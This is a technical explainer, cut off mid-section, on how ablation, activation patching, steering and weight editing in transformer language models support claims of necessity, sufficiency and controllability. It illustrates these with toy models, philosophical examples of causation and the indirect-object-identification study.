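# Necessity, sufficiency and controllability in the causal analysis of neural networks

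## The experiments and the claims drawn from them

Causal analysis of neural networks means changing something inside a network and observing what happens to its output. A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations governed by numbers called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers and no programmer chooses them, so nobody knows in advance what a given part of the network does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how these networks work internally, try to find out by removing parts, copying values from one run into another, pushing values in a chosen direction or rewriting weights, and then observing which behaviours remain.

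Researchers draw three kinds of conclusion from experiments on part of a network. The part may be necessary for a behaviour, so that the behaviour fails without it. It may be sufficient, so that restoring it brings the behaviour back. It may also give control, so that setting it to a chosen value produces the desired behaviour. A part can pass the test for any one of these properties and fail the tests for the others.

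### Inside a transformer

Most of the experiments are on transformer language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. After "The Colosseum is in", a competent model gives "Rome" a high logit.

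In between, the model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between token positions: one head might carry information about "Colosseum" to the position of "in", where the answer has to appear. Its multilayer perceptron, or MLP, consists of simple units called neurons and transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it works on. An article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research, describes both as reading from a shared stream and then writing to it by addition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as

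$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the vector once the attention heads have added their part. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.) The vector at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. This running sum is the residual stream, and after the last layer a final matrix converts it into logits.

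The additive structure makes the network's components unusually easy to isolate. An experimenter can stop the computation at any layer, read every value, overwrite some of them and let the computation continue. Subtracting one head's contribution does not change the other terms already in the sum, but every later layer receives a different input and may respond differently.

A component is any part of the network on which someone can intervene, such as a layer, a head, a neuron, or a set of these. Its activation is the numerical value it takes while the network processes a particular input. A direction in activation space can also be a component. For example, a researcher can average the residual stream over many prompts about landmarks in Paris, then subtract the same average for landmarks in Rome. The resulting vector points from "Rome-like" to "Paris-like" activations, and the dot product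 of any activation with it roughly indicates where that activation lies between the two. Barez and colleagues regard the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation and list counterexamples.

### Five procedures on one prompt

A probe changes nothing in the model. The researcher runs the model on a few hundred sentences about landmarks, saves the residual stream at the last token of each landmark's name, labels each saved vector with the correct city, and fits a simple classifier to predict the label. If the classifier also predicts the right city for the Colosseum, which was not in the fitting data, then information about the city is present at that point in the network. But the model may not use it. Barez and colleagues point out that the information can be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers, or that the classifier may rely on something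 merely correlated with the city, such as an Italian-looking name.

Ablation is the simplest intervention. The researcher runs "The Colosseum is in" once and records the logits, then runs it again with the chosen head's output replaced by an uninformative value, such as zero or the head's average over many texts. The choice of value can itself alter the result. If "Rome" loses its lead, the answer depended on something the head supplied, but the ablation doesn't show what. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) observe in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the activations on this prompt carry many facts at once, including that the sentence is in English, that it concerns the Colosseum, and that it states a location. Deleting an activation damages the answer if any of these facts mattered.

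Activation patching narrows the question by using two prompts that differ in one respect. Take "The Colosseum is in" as the clean prompt and "The Louvre is in" as the corrupted one. In the version called denoising, the researcher

1. runs the clean prompt and saves the activations;
2. runs the corrupted prompt, which yields "Paris";
3. runs the corrupted prompt again, but overwrites one component's activation with its saved clean value, and checks whether "Rome" comes back.

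In noising, the researcher instead copies an activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run and checks whether "Rome" disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda warn against treating noising and denoising as symmetric, because noising damages one component in a run that otherwise works, while denoising repairs one component in a run that otherwise leads to the wrong answer.

A patching result concerns only the difference between the two prompts. If the second prompt is "Il Colosseo è dentro", patching finds components that handle the language of the sentence. If both prompts name the Colosseum but the correct completion is its city in one and its country in the other, patching finds the components that select which fact about the Colosseum to produce.

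In steering, the researcher adds a direction $v$ to the model's activations instead of substituting an activation from another run. For example, $v$ might be the Rome-to-Paris difference described above. While the model processes "The Colosseum is in", the researcher replaces the residual stream $h$ at a chosen layer with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The researcher hopes the model will answer "Paris" and otherwise write as it did before. The change lasts only while the researcher keeps adding the vector.

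Weight editing alters the model itself. The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their illustration moves Seattle's Space Needle to Paris, and the same recipe would move the Colosseum. It treats the output matrix $W$ of one middle-layer MLP as a lookup table, in which an input vector (the key) identifies a subject and the output vector (the value) carries facts about it. The researcher first finds the key $k_*$ for the Colosseum by averaging the MLP's internal activation over short random texts that end in its name. A numerical search then finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for disturbing what the model predicts after "The Colosseum is a". The last step changes the matrix:

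$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives $Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$, so the Colosseum's key now retrieves the new value. Meng and colleagues estimate the matrix $C$ from Wikipedia text. It summarizes the keys the layer normally receives and shapes the edit to disturb other lookups as little as possible. Every later run uses the altered matrix, including runs on untested prompts.

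| Procedure | What the researcher changes | How long the change lasts | What the researcher looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Nothing | No change | Whether a property is readable from activations |
| Ablation | An activation, to an uninformative value | One run | What breaks |
| Noising | An activation in a clean run, to its corrupted value | One run | What breaks |
| Denoising | An activation in a corrupted run, to its clean value | One run | What comes back |
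| Steering | Activations, by adding a multiple of a direction | Each run in which someone applies it | Whether the output moves as intended |
| Weight editing | Parameters | Every later run | Whether the new behaviour appears, and what else moves |

### Measuring an effect

Interventions seldom flip an answer cleanly, so researchers need a graded measure. The usual one is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Here that is Rome's logit minus Paris's. Invented numbers will do to show how it works. Say the clean run gives Rome 14 and Paris 10, a difference of $+4$, and the corrupted run gives Rome 10 and Paris 12, a difference of $-2$. A denoising patch on some head then yields Rome 13 and Paris 10.5, a difference of $+2.5$. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express such a result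 as the fraction of the clean-to-corrupted gap that the patch recovers:

$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{2.5 - (-2)}{4 - (-2)} = 0.75.$$

Zero means the patch had no effect, and one means it fully restored the clean result. For noising, the corresponding measure is the fraction of the gap lost. A patch that lowers the clean run from $+4$ to $+1$ loses $3/6$, or half, of the gap. Either fraction can fall below zero or exceed one, and both become erratic when the clean and corrupted runs barely differ.

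A component that raises the logits of all city names equally would look important for this particular fact if we measured the probability of "Rome", but the logit difference cancels out its effect. Probability also responds unevenly to changes in a logit. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

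The logit difference can also mislead. For example, a patch might disrupt the corrupted run so that Rome and Paris both end up with a logit of 8. The difference is then zero, so the formula gives a recovery of a third of the gap ($2/6$), even though Rome's logit fell from 10 to 8 and the patch restored no information about the Colosseum. Checking the individual logits as well guards against this error.

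Published recovery fractions depend on how the prompt was corrupted as well as on which component was restored. Meng and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the vectors for the subject's name. Over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at a single point, layer 15 at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, or about 47% of the loss, which is a lot for one place in a large network. When Zhang and Nanda patched the MLP layers of the same model, adding noise produced a sharp peak in the middle layers. The peak mostly disappeared when they swapped in a different subject instead, and it was two to five times as high under noise.

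### One sentence, three claims

Suppose a researcher reports that an MLP layer "is responsible for" the answer "Rome". This could be a claim of necessity, meaning that the model would stop answering "Rome" without the layer. Ablation and noising provide evidence about that. It could also be a claim of sufficiency, which denoising tests, meaning that the layer carries what the model needs, so that restoring it in a run about the Louvre would bring "Rome" back. An engineer might instead read it as a claim of controllability, meaning that the layer is the place to intervene to make the model say something else. Unlike the other two claims, controllability also requires that the change go in the intended direction and leave other behaviour alone.

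Evidence for one reading may not bear on the others. If two heads each carry the landmark's identity, deleting one may leave the output unchanged, even though restoring either would bring "Rome" back. Control can also fail when localization, the search for the components that carry a behaviour, seems to have succeeded. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, found two late layers in the model Phi-4-14B that push the output towards the error, but steering flipped only 6 of 145 held-out cases.

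Researchers also disagree about the labels, especially "sufficient". Heimersheim and Nanda call a clean activation sufficient if placing it in a corrupted run restores the behaviour while the rest of the network keeps running. Barez and colleagues call a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out some computation, sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is replaced, which is a much harder test. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) applies the word to steering because adding a direction can make a behaviour appear. It is clearer to call the first sufficiency to restore and the second sufficiency in isolation, and to count steering results as evidence about controllability.

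In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, comparing the strength of each claim's verb, such as "encodes" or "mediates", with the kind of evidence behind it. Roughly half the claims could be read more strongly than their evidence supports. This count depends on how the annotators read ordinary verbs, and Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings. That seems fair, but a reader who acts on the stronger reading will still go wrong.

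### Three uses

People use these results mainly for monitoring, auditing and behaviour control. Monitoring means detecting a state or behaviour as the model runs, for example with a probe that flags activations resembling those that accompany a lie. Auditing means investigating what a model would do and why, often before release. An auditor might search for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on behaviour the model otherwise never shows. Behaviour control means changing what a model does by steering it or editing its weights. Barez and colleagues prioritise scalability and robustness for monitoring, a high rate of finding real problems for auditing, and precision for steering and editing.

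In the Colosseum example, someone monitoring the model wants to know that it is about to say "Rome". An auditor wants to know whether it would also say "Rome" in Italian, or when a user insists on Paris, and how it reaches that answer. Someone controlling the model wants it to say "Paris" for the Colosseum without changing its answers about the Pantheon.

Whether someone needs to show necessity, sufficiency or controllability depends on their purpose. A monitor doesn't intervene on the model, so a signal that reliably accompanies the behaviour might be enough even if it fails every causal test, at least until something breaks the correlation. An auditor who wants to conclude that a model has no hidden route to some behaviour seems to need far more than one successful ablation. An engineer with a steering vector may not care how the model ordinarily produces the behaviour, as long as the vector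 has the intended effect on the prompts that matter and damages nothing else.

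## Exact definitions and a small example

To test necessity, sufficiency or controllability, an experimenter compares an ordinary run of a network with a run in which they have overwritten part of it, so one notation covers all three. Let $C(x)$ be the activation of component $C$ on input $x$, and let $m(x)$ be the metric on an ordinary run, for instance the logit for Rome minus the logit for Paris. Then $m(x;\,C\leftarrow v)$ is the same metric when the network runs on $x$ with $C$ set to $v$ and every later component recomputed. The behaviour counts as present when the metric is above zero.

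### The claims as formulas

A component is necessary for a behaviour on a set of inputs $D$, with replacement value $r(x)$, if every $x$ in $D$ satisfies

$$m(x) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad m(x;\,C\leftarrow r(x)) \le 0.$$

The replacement might be zero, an average over many texts, or the activation from a corrupted prompt.

Sufficiency to restore concerns pairs of inputs, a clean $x$ and a corrupted $x'$. The component is sufficient on a set of pairs if each of them satisfies

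$$m(x) > 0, \quad m(x') \le 0 \quad\text{and}\quad m(x';\,C\leftarrow C(x)) > 0.$$

Everything outside $C$ keeps running on the corrupted input. Sufficiency in isolation concerns the clean input alone. With $\overline{C}$ standing for all the components outside $C$, it requires

$$m(x;\,\overline{C}\leftarrow r(x)) > 0.$$

Controllability takes more specifying. The experimenter chooses a set $V$ of values, states in advance which sign $t(v)$ of the metric each value should produce, and lists the other behaviours $n_1, n_2, \dots$ that should stay as they were. The component gives control on $D$ if, for every $x$ in $D$, every $v$ in $V$ and every $n_j$ on the list,

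$$\operatorname{sign}\, m(x;\,C\leftarrow v) = t(v) \quad\text{and}\quad |n_j(x;\,C\leftarrow v) - n_j(x)| \le \varepsilon.$$

The set $V$ must include values that should change the answer, since we learn nothing from a value that reproduces the model's own answer. In steering, $v$ is $C(x)+\alpha d$ for some direction $d$, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest side effect the experimenter will tolerate.

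Very few components of real networks pass any of these tests on every input, so researchers report the share of inputs on which a component passes, or the average change in the metric. These two summaries can support different conclusions.

### Two heads and an offset

Suppose a model chooses between two answers, A and B, by computing the score

$$s = a_1 + a_2 + b.$$

The model answers A when the score is positive and B when it is negative. In the score, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the outputs of two attention heads, and $b$ is a fixed offset. Both heads output 5 on input A, for which answer A is right, and 1 on input B.

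With $b=-4$, the scores are $5+5-4=+6$ on input A and $1+1-4=-2$ on input B, so the model gets both right. Copying $a_1$ from input A into the run on input B (denoising) raises the score to $5+1-4=+2$ and flips the answer to A, so $a_1$ is sufficient to restore that answer. Copying $a_1$ from input B into the run on input A (noising) lowers the score to $1+5-4=+2$, but the answer is still A, so $a_1$ is not necessary.

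If only the offset changes, to $b=-8$, the ordinary scores become $+2$ and $-6$, and both answers are still right. Copying $a_1$ from A into B gives $5+1-8=-2$, which does not restore A's answer. Copying it from B into A gives $1+5-8=-2$, which breaks A's answer. The head is now necessary but no longer sufficient, even though its activations are the same.

Noising and denoising give equal scores here because both leave one head at 5 and the other at 1. Denoising $a_1$ in B produces the same state as noising $a_2$ in A. In general, if a set of parts accounts for the whole difference between two inputs, and none of the parts feeds into another, then restoring some of them is the same as corrupting the rest. A group of such parts is therefore sufficient to restore the output if and only if the remaining parts, taken together, are not necessary. Since $a_1$ and $a_2$ are interchangeable, $a_1$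 must be either sufficient or necessary, but not both.

The recovery fraction is the same in both settings. At $b=-4$ the denoising patch recovers $(2-(-2))/(6-(-2)) = 4/8$ of the gap, and at $b=-8$ it recovers $(-2-(-6))/(2-(-6)) = 4/8$. Noising also loses half the gap in both. The settings differ only in which side of zero the halfway point falls on. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous metrics for exploring a network for a related reason. If a metric depends only on the final answer, researchers can miss a large contribution that stops short of the threshold, or give all the credit to whichever contribution crosses it. They think accuracy is fine for confirming a finished hypothesis. Anyone who reports necessity as a yes-or-no property has chosen a threshold, even if they don't state it.

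Whether $a_1$ is necessary also depends on the replacement value. At $b=-8$, it is necessary if the replacement is 1. If the researcher instead uses the head's average over a dataset in which three quarters of the inputs resemble input A, the replacement is 4. The score on input A is then $4+5-8=+1$, so $a_1$ is not necessary.

### AND gates, OR gates and majorities

Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same contrast with logic gates. The model is an OR gate at $b=-4$, where it answers A if either head has its high value, and an AND gate at $b=-8$, where both must. Denoising one component at a time finds both inputs of an OR gate and neither input of an AND gate, and noising does the reverse. They suggest that in real transformers, OR gates correspond to parallel components, such as backup heads that take over when another head fails, and AND gates correspond to components in series, such as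 a head that depends on an earlier one.

In their invented example, an AND gate completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising identifies the head, the neuron and the vectors for both words as necessary, while denoising identifies only the neuron as sufficient. Restoring the neuron alone is enough because its clean activation already contains the results of the earlier clean computation. So a component can be sufficient to restore a behaviour even if it is only the last step of the mechanism.

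Both searches can miss heads that matter. Suppose three heads each contribute 5 on input A and 1 on input B, with $b=-9$. The scores are $+6$ and $-6$. Restoring one head in B gives $5+1+1-9=-2$, and corrupting one head in A gives $1+5+5-9=+2$. Neither patch changes the sign, so no single head is necessary or sufficient, although together the three produce the entire difference between the inputs. A researcher who patched one head at a time in both directions and looked only at the answers would wrongly rule out all three.

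### Control without the other two, and the reverse

This example returns to two heads and $b=-4$, and adds a third part $c$ that is 0 on both inputs, so that $s=a_1+a_2+c+b$. Patching $c$ in either direction or ablating it to zero leaves it at 0, so $c$ is neither necessary nor sufficient. Yet forcing $c$ to any value above 2 on input B flips the answer. For example, setting it to $+3$ moves the score from $-2$ to $+1$. An engineer who can set $c$ can therefore control the model's answer, even though the model does not use $c$ on these inputs.

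How useful $c$ is for control depends on what else it affects. Suppose the model also answers an unrelated yes-or-no question with the score $c+4$, where positive means yes. Setting $c$ to $+3$ leaves that answer at yes, but changing the answer on input A to B requires a value below $-6$, which changes the unrelated answer to no. If the engineer wants to preserve the unrelated answer, $c$ gives control in only one direction.

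The opposite case is a gate $g$ that multiplies the whole score:

$$s = g\,(a_1+a_2+c+b).$$

The gate $g$ is never negative and equals 1 on both inputs. Zeroing it makes the score 0 and leaves the model with no answer, so under zero ablation $g$ is necessary for answer A on input A and for answer B on input B. Patching it from one input to the other has no effect because it replaces 1 with 1. No positive value changes the sign of the score, so $g$ can change the size of the score but cannot switch the model between A and B.

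| Part | Score on A after zeroing the part | Score on A with the part's B value | Score on B with the part's A value | Values that flip B to answer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$, with $b=-4$ | $+1$ | $+2$ | $+2$ | Above 3 |
| $a_1$, with $b=-8$ | $-3$ | $-2$ | $-2$ | Above 7 |
| $c$, with $b=-4$ | $+6$ | $+6$ | $-2$ | Above 2 |
| $g$, with $b=-4$ | $0$ | $+6$ | $-2$ | None |

At $b=-8$, the head $a_1$ can still flip input B, but only with a value above 7, and it never exceeds 5 on these two inputs. The head can therefore control the output when set outside its ordinary range, even though it fails the test of sufficiency.

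Zeroing and patching give different results for the gate $g$ because patching detects only what differs between the two inputs, and the gate is 1 on both. Copying $a_1$ from input A into the run on input B restores answer A while $g$ keeps running. Zeroing everything except $a_1$ also removes the gate, and the score is 0. So $a_1$ is sufficient to restore the answer but not sufficient in isolation.

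### Contrast and level

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, turns part of this into a theorem. The network in the theorem adds up an unconditional part $F_0$ and several carriers, each a fixed direction $v_i$ multiplied by a coefficient $\alpha_i(x)$ that depends on the input:

$$F(x) = F_0(x) + \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,v_i, \qquad s(x) = \psi(F(x)) + b.$$

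The linear function $\psi$ maps the sum to a score, and $\beta_i = \psi(v_i)$ is the effect of one unit of carrier $i$ on that score. Patching copies the carrier from input A into input B. This changes B's score by $\beta_i\,(\alpha_i(x_A)-\alpha_i(x_B))$, so it measures a contrast between the two inputs. Ablation deletes the carrier from B and changes the score by $-\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_B)$, which measures the carrier's absolute level on B.

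In the two-head model, patching $a_1$ into B adds 4 to the score, and deleting it from B subtracts 1. The size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other. If we treat the offset $b$ as a component, its contrast is zero, so patching it has no effect, but deleting it when $b=-4$ moves B's score from $-2$ to $+2$ and flips the answer. A component that contributes 5 on input A and 0 on input B has a contrast of 5, so patching it into B adds 5, but deleting it from B has no effect.

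This split differs from the one between AND and OR. Noising and denoising both move a carrier by its contrast, so in an additive model their effects are equal in size, and only the threshold separates necessity from sufficiency. Khemais instead compares a patch with a deletion on the same receiving input, and the deletion tests whether the carrier is necessary for the answer that input already gets. The theorem includes a constructed example with two or more carriers. Every $\beta_i$ is 1, every coefficient is 1 on input A and $-\tfrac12$ on input B, and the offset makes B's score $-1$. Patching any single carrier adds $\tfrac32$ to B's score and flips its answer, while deleting one adds only $\tfrac12$ and leaves the answer unchanged.

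Khemais found a similar split in a small transformer trained to look up values by key, where a marker token indicates whether the displayed key is genuine or scrambled. Patching the output of the first layer's MLP flipped the model's top answer in 85% of cases, with a median recovery of 1.043. Ablating the weights that feed the same place still left 57% of the receiving inputs correct. In the additive model, the fractions recovered by $F_0$ and all the carriers sum to exactly one, so a single carrier can exceed one only if the other fractions sum to a negative number. The model therefore doesn't support Khemais's explanation that the recovery above one comes from redundancy. In the constructed case with two carriers, each patch recovers only half the gap.

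The theorem also assumes that deleting one carrier leaves the rest unchanged, but in a transformer later components depend on earlier ones. Khemais tested the effect of this on 39 ablations in five trained networks. The more the ablated components interacted, the less often the additive model predicted the edited network's answer (rank correlation $-0.83$). The formulas are therefore exact for sums but only approximate for networks. Even without exact numbers, a failed ablation is weak evidence against a component that patching has implicated.

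### Two rocks and one bottle

Philosophers call the $b=-4$ case overdetermination. In one example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither rock is a cause, because the bottle would have shattered without it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) takes this example from Ned Hall and argues that, for the same reason, ablation studies systematically miss components that duplicate one another.

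How much they miss depends on the arithmetic. In the two-head model at $b=-4$, noising $a_1$ leaves the answer alone but lowers the score from $+6$ to $+2$, so anyone who records the score will notice the head. Now cap the heads' joint contribution at 6:

$$s = \min(a_1+a_2,\,6) - 4.$$

Input A scores $+2$ and input B scores $-2$. Noising either head in A leaves $1+5=6$, so the score stays at $+2$ and the measured loss is zero. Denoising either head in B also gives $+2$, a full recovery. Mueller describes this kind of plateau but conceded in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, where contributions to the same effect usually add up. Researchers had already documented preemption, in which one cause keeps another from acting. In the documented case, a backup head has its effect only after someone ablates the main head.

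Two philosophical repairs can be turned into experiments. J. L. Mackie proposed in 1965 that a cause is a necessary part of some set of conditions that is sufficient for the effect, even if another set would also have been sufficient. At $b=-4$, $a_1=5$ and the offset together guarantee answer A for any $a_2$ between 1 and 5, but the offset alone does not, so $a_1$ qualifies as a cause. The same reasoning applies to $a_2$. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's 2005 definition allows us to test whether the effect depends on the cause under altered circumstances. Suzy's rock is a cause because whether the bottle breaks depends on it when Billy does not throw. The corresponding test on the model is to lower $a_2$ to 1 on input A, which gives $+2$, and then lower $a_1$ to 1 as well, which gives $-2$.

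Both repairs require the experimenter to ablate combinations, and there are too many to try them all, since 20 heads have over a million subsets. Mueller recommends greedy search as a compromise, along with varied data and two tests per component, one that removes it where it is active and one that injects it where it is not. Injection detects duplicates, since one rock is enough to break an otherwise safe bottle. It would still miss the heads in the three-head majority, where no single head ever changes the answer.

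Mueller also warns that in a chain of dependences, the last step may not depend on the first. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depended on ducking, and the ducking depended on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, an early component can be necessary for a later one to activate, and the later one can be necessary for the answer, even if the early one is not necessary for the answer. Researchers who draw a circuit as a series of arrows, each showing a local dependence, still have to test directly whether the output depends on the first component.

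### Probabilities of causation

The formulas so far give a verdict for one input or one pair. Over a population of cases, necessity and sufficiency become probabilities, and Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, set out definitions that Pearl had introduced a year earlier. Let $x$ mean that the supposed cause is present and $x'$ that it is absent, and let $y$ and $y'$ mean that the effect does or does not occur. Write $y_x$ for "the effect would occur if someone made the cause present". Then

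$$PN = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y), \qquad PS = P(y_x \mid x', y'), \qquad PNS = P(y_x,\, y'_{x'}).$$

The probability of necessity, PN, covers cases in which cause and effect both occurred. It is the share of them in which the effect would have failed without the cause. The probability of sufficiency, PS, covers cases in which neither occurred, and is the share in which adding the cause would have produced the effect. PNS is the share of all cases in which the effect would follow the cause both ways. One equation links them:

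$$PNS = P(x,y)\,PN + P(x',y')\,PS.$$

For the two-head model, let $x$ mean that $a_1$ is 5, $x'$ that $a_1$ is 1, and $y$ that the model answers A. Inputs A and B are equally common. At $b=-4$, PN is 0 and PS is 1. At $b=-8$, PN is 1 and PS is 0. PNS is one half in both cases.

The average effect of $a_1$ is the share of inputs that get answer A with $a_1$ forced to 5, minus the share with $a_1$ forced to 1. This is $1-\tfrac12=\tfrac12$ at $b=-4$ and $\tfrac12-0=\tfrac12$ at $b=-8$. If a researcher publishes only this average, readers can't tell that the head is dispensable at $b=-4$ but necessary at $b=-8$.

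In medicine, averages may be the only data available, because no patient can be observed both with and without the drug. Tian and Pearl use these averages to derive bounds on the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS). With experimental data alone, PNS is at least the average effect, $P(y_x)-P(y_{x'})$. It can't exceed either the share of cases in which the outcome would occur with the cause or the share in which it would not occur without the cause.

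If half of all patients recover with a drug and half recover without it, PNS can be anything from zero to one half. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure half the patients and prevent the recovery of the other half. When the cause never prevents the effect, and the researcher also knows how often cause and effect occur without interference, the ambiguity disappears:

$$PN = \frac{P(y)-P(y_{x'})}{P(x,y)}.$$

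For the two-head model this gives $(\tfrac12-\tfrac12)/\tfrac12=0$ at $b=-4$ and $(\tfrac12-0)/\tfrac12=1$ at $b=-8$, both correct.

An invented court case in the same paper shows how wrong an average can be about an individual. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients assigned a drug died, against 14 of every 1,000 without it. The usual calculation, $(0.016-0.014)/0.016$, gives a 12.5% chance that the drug caused a given user's death. Outside the trial, 2 of every 1,000 patients who chose the drug died, and 28 of every 1,000 who avoided it. If the two groups are equally large, $P(y)$ is 0.015 and $P(x,y)$ is 0.001, so PN is $(0.015-0.014)/0.001=1$. Every patient who chose the drug and died would therefore have lived without it. The figures are extreme enough that this holds even if the drug sometimes saves lives. The trial did not show this because terminal patients avoided the drug when they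 had a choice, so those who chose it and died were not like the average patient.

### From averages to a single run

Joshi and colleagues bring this reasoning to interpretability by way of Pearl's causal ladder, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different. Patching a set of components $S$ over many prompts establishes, on their account, that the average output changes:

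$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[p(y \mid do(h_S := \tilde h_S),\, x)\big] \neq \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[p(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $do$ marks a value that the experimenter imposes. The claim that $S$ was necessary for the answer to a particular prompt $x_0$ is a different one, $y_{h_S\leftarrow 0}(x_0)\neq y(x_0)$. It belongs on the counterfactual rung, and they hold that evidence from one rung doesn't license claims on the next.

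This is correct as an argument about averages, as the two-head model illustrates. But Joshi and colleagues go further. They imagine a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have answered if layer 5 had taken the value it takes for the Colosseum. The standard method for answering such a question is to infer the background factors behind what actually happened, change the variable of interest, and compute the outcome with the background factors held fixed. They maintain that ordinary activation patching only changes the variable, because it lacks a structural model of how the variables interact.

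This does not seem to hold for a neural network. A patient's background factors are mostly unknown, and nobody can return the patient to the moment before treatment. A network's only background factor is its input, which the researcher has, and the structural model is the network itself, with every equation and weight available. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) formally treats a network as a deterministic causal model, in which the input and the intervention together fix every activation and the output. Running the Eiffel Tower prompt again with layer 5 overwritten carries out the whole recipe. (If the model draws its next token at random, the researcher has to reuse the same random numbers or compare logits.) Tian and Pearl remark that nobody can ever observe the joint event behind PNS, in which the effect occurs with the cause and would not occur without it, but two runs of a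 network on the same prompt are enough to observe it.

Misleading averages are then easy to remedy. A researcher who has ablated a head on 200 prompts already has a result for each one, and can publish how many answers changed, and which, alongside the mean. Joshi and colleagues hold a position close to this one. They endorse testing with both noising and denoising as a practical step towards establishing necessity, and they list as an open question when patching coincides with a genuine counterfactual. For a claim about activations in a single deterministic run, patching always coincides with a genuine counterfactual once the researcher has fixed the replacement value and decided which other parts may respond.

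A claim of necessity must specify what stays fixed, because that choice can change the verdict. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) reserves "counterfactual" for changes produced by altering the input and running the unchanged network. Suppose we ask what the two-head model would have answered on input A, at $b=-4$, if $a_1$ had been 1. Overwriting $a_1$ gives $+2$ and answer A. But the only inputs on which $a_1$ is 1 may resemble input B, where $a_2$ is also 1. In that case, altering the input until $a_1$ reaches 1 gives $-2$ and answer B. Overwriting $a_1$ isolates its contribution with $a_2$ held fixed, while altering the input shows which answer normally accompanies a low $a_1$. Overwriting is probably more useful for investigating the mechanism, and altering the input for predicting behaviour on ordinary inputs.

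Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to answer than counterfactuals about activations. Rerunning the network shows exactly what the model would have output with the Colosseum's activation in layer 5. But to find what it would have output if it had represented the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome, we must first specify which change in the activations counts as that change in representation. The Colosseum's activation may also encode the building's age and shape, so copying it over could change these along with the location. Joshi and colleagues describe the general difficulty using sentiment and topic. If the two always change together in the available data, we can't use that data to identify either one separately. Two directions might then predict sentiment equally well but have different effects when removed.

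The two-head model has the same problem on a small scale. Suppose both heads carry the concept "the landmark is in Rome", and take $b=-4$. If a researcher equates the concept with $a_1$, it is not necessary for answer A, because replacing $a_1$ leaves a score of $+2$. If the researcher equates it with the pair, it is necessary, because replacing both gives $-2$. Both results are exact, so repeating the tests would not settle which one is about the concept.

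## Necessity: what removing a component shows

A drop in performance after an ablation shows only that the behaviour got worse on the prompts tested, when the chosen value replaced the component's output and the rest of the network could respond to the change. It doesn't show that the component stores the relevant fact or serves only this behaviour. If removing a component does no harm, the component may still have contributed to the behaviour when it was present.

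Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, ran into these problems in what has become the standard test case. They studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, on sentences that break off just before a name. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right completion is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. The model gives the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of such sentences. Removing the MLP layers one at a time did little harm, except for the first. Removing all the later MLPs together left the model unable to do the task, so they matter as a group, even though single ablations would suggest they do nothing. The harm from removing the first MLP doesn't show that it handles the names specifically, because it may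 prepare every token for every task.

### What to put in the component's place

Wang and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary replacement for a head's output. Later components may rely on the head's average output effectively as a constant, and zeroing the head removes that constant along with the information. Wang and colleagues instead used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of texts. An average over IOI sentences would still carry the signal that a name is repeated, because every such sentence repeats one. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, separately for each sentence template, to remove the information about repetition while preserving the grammar.

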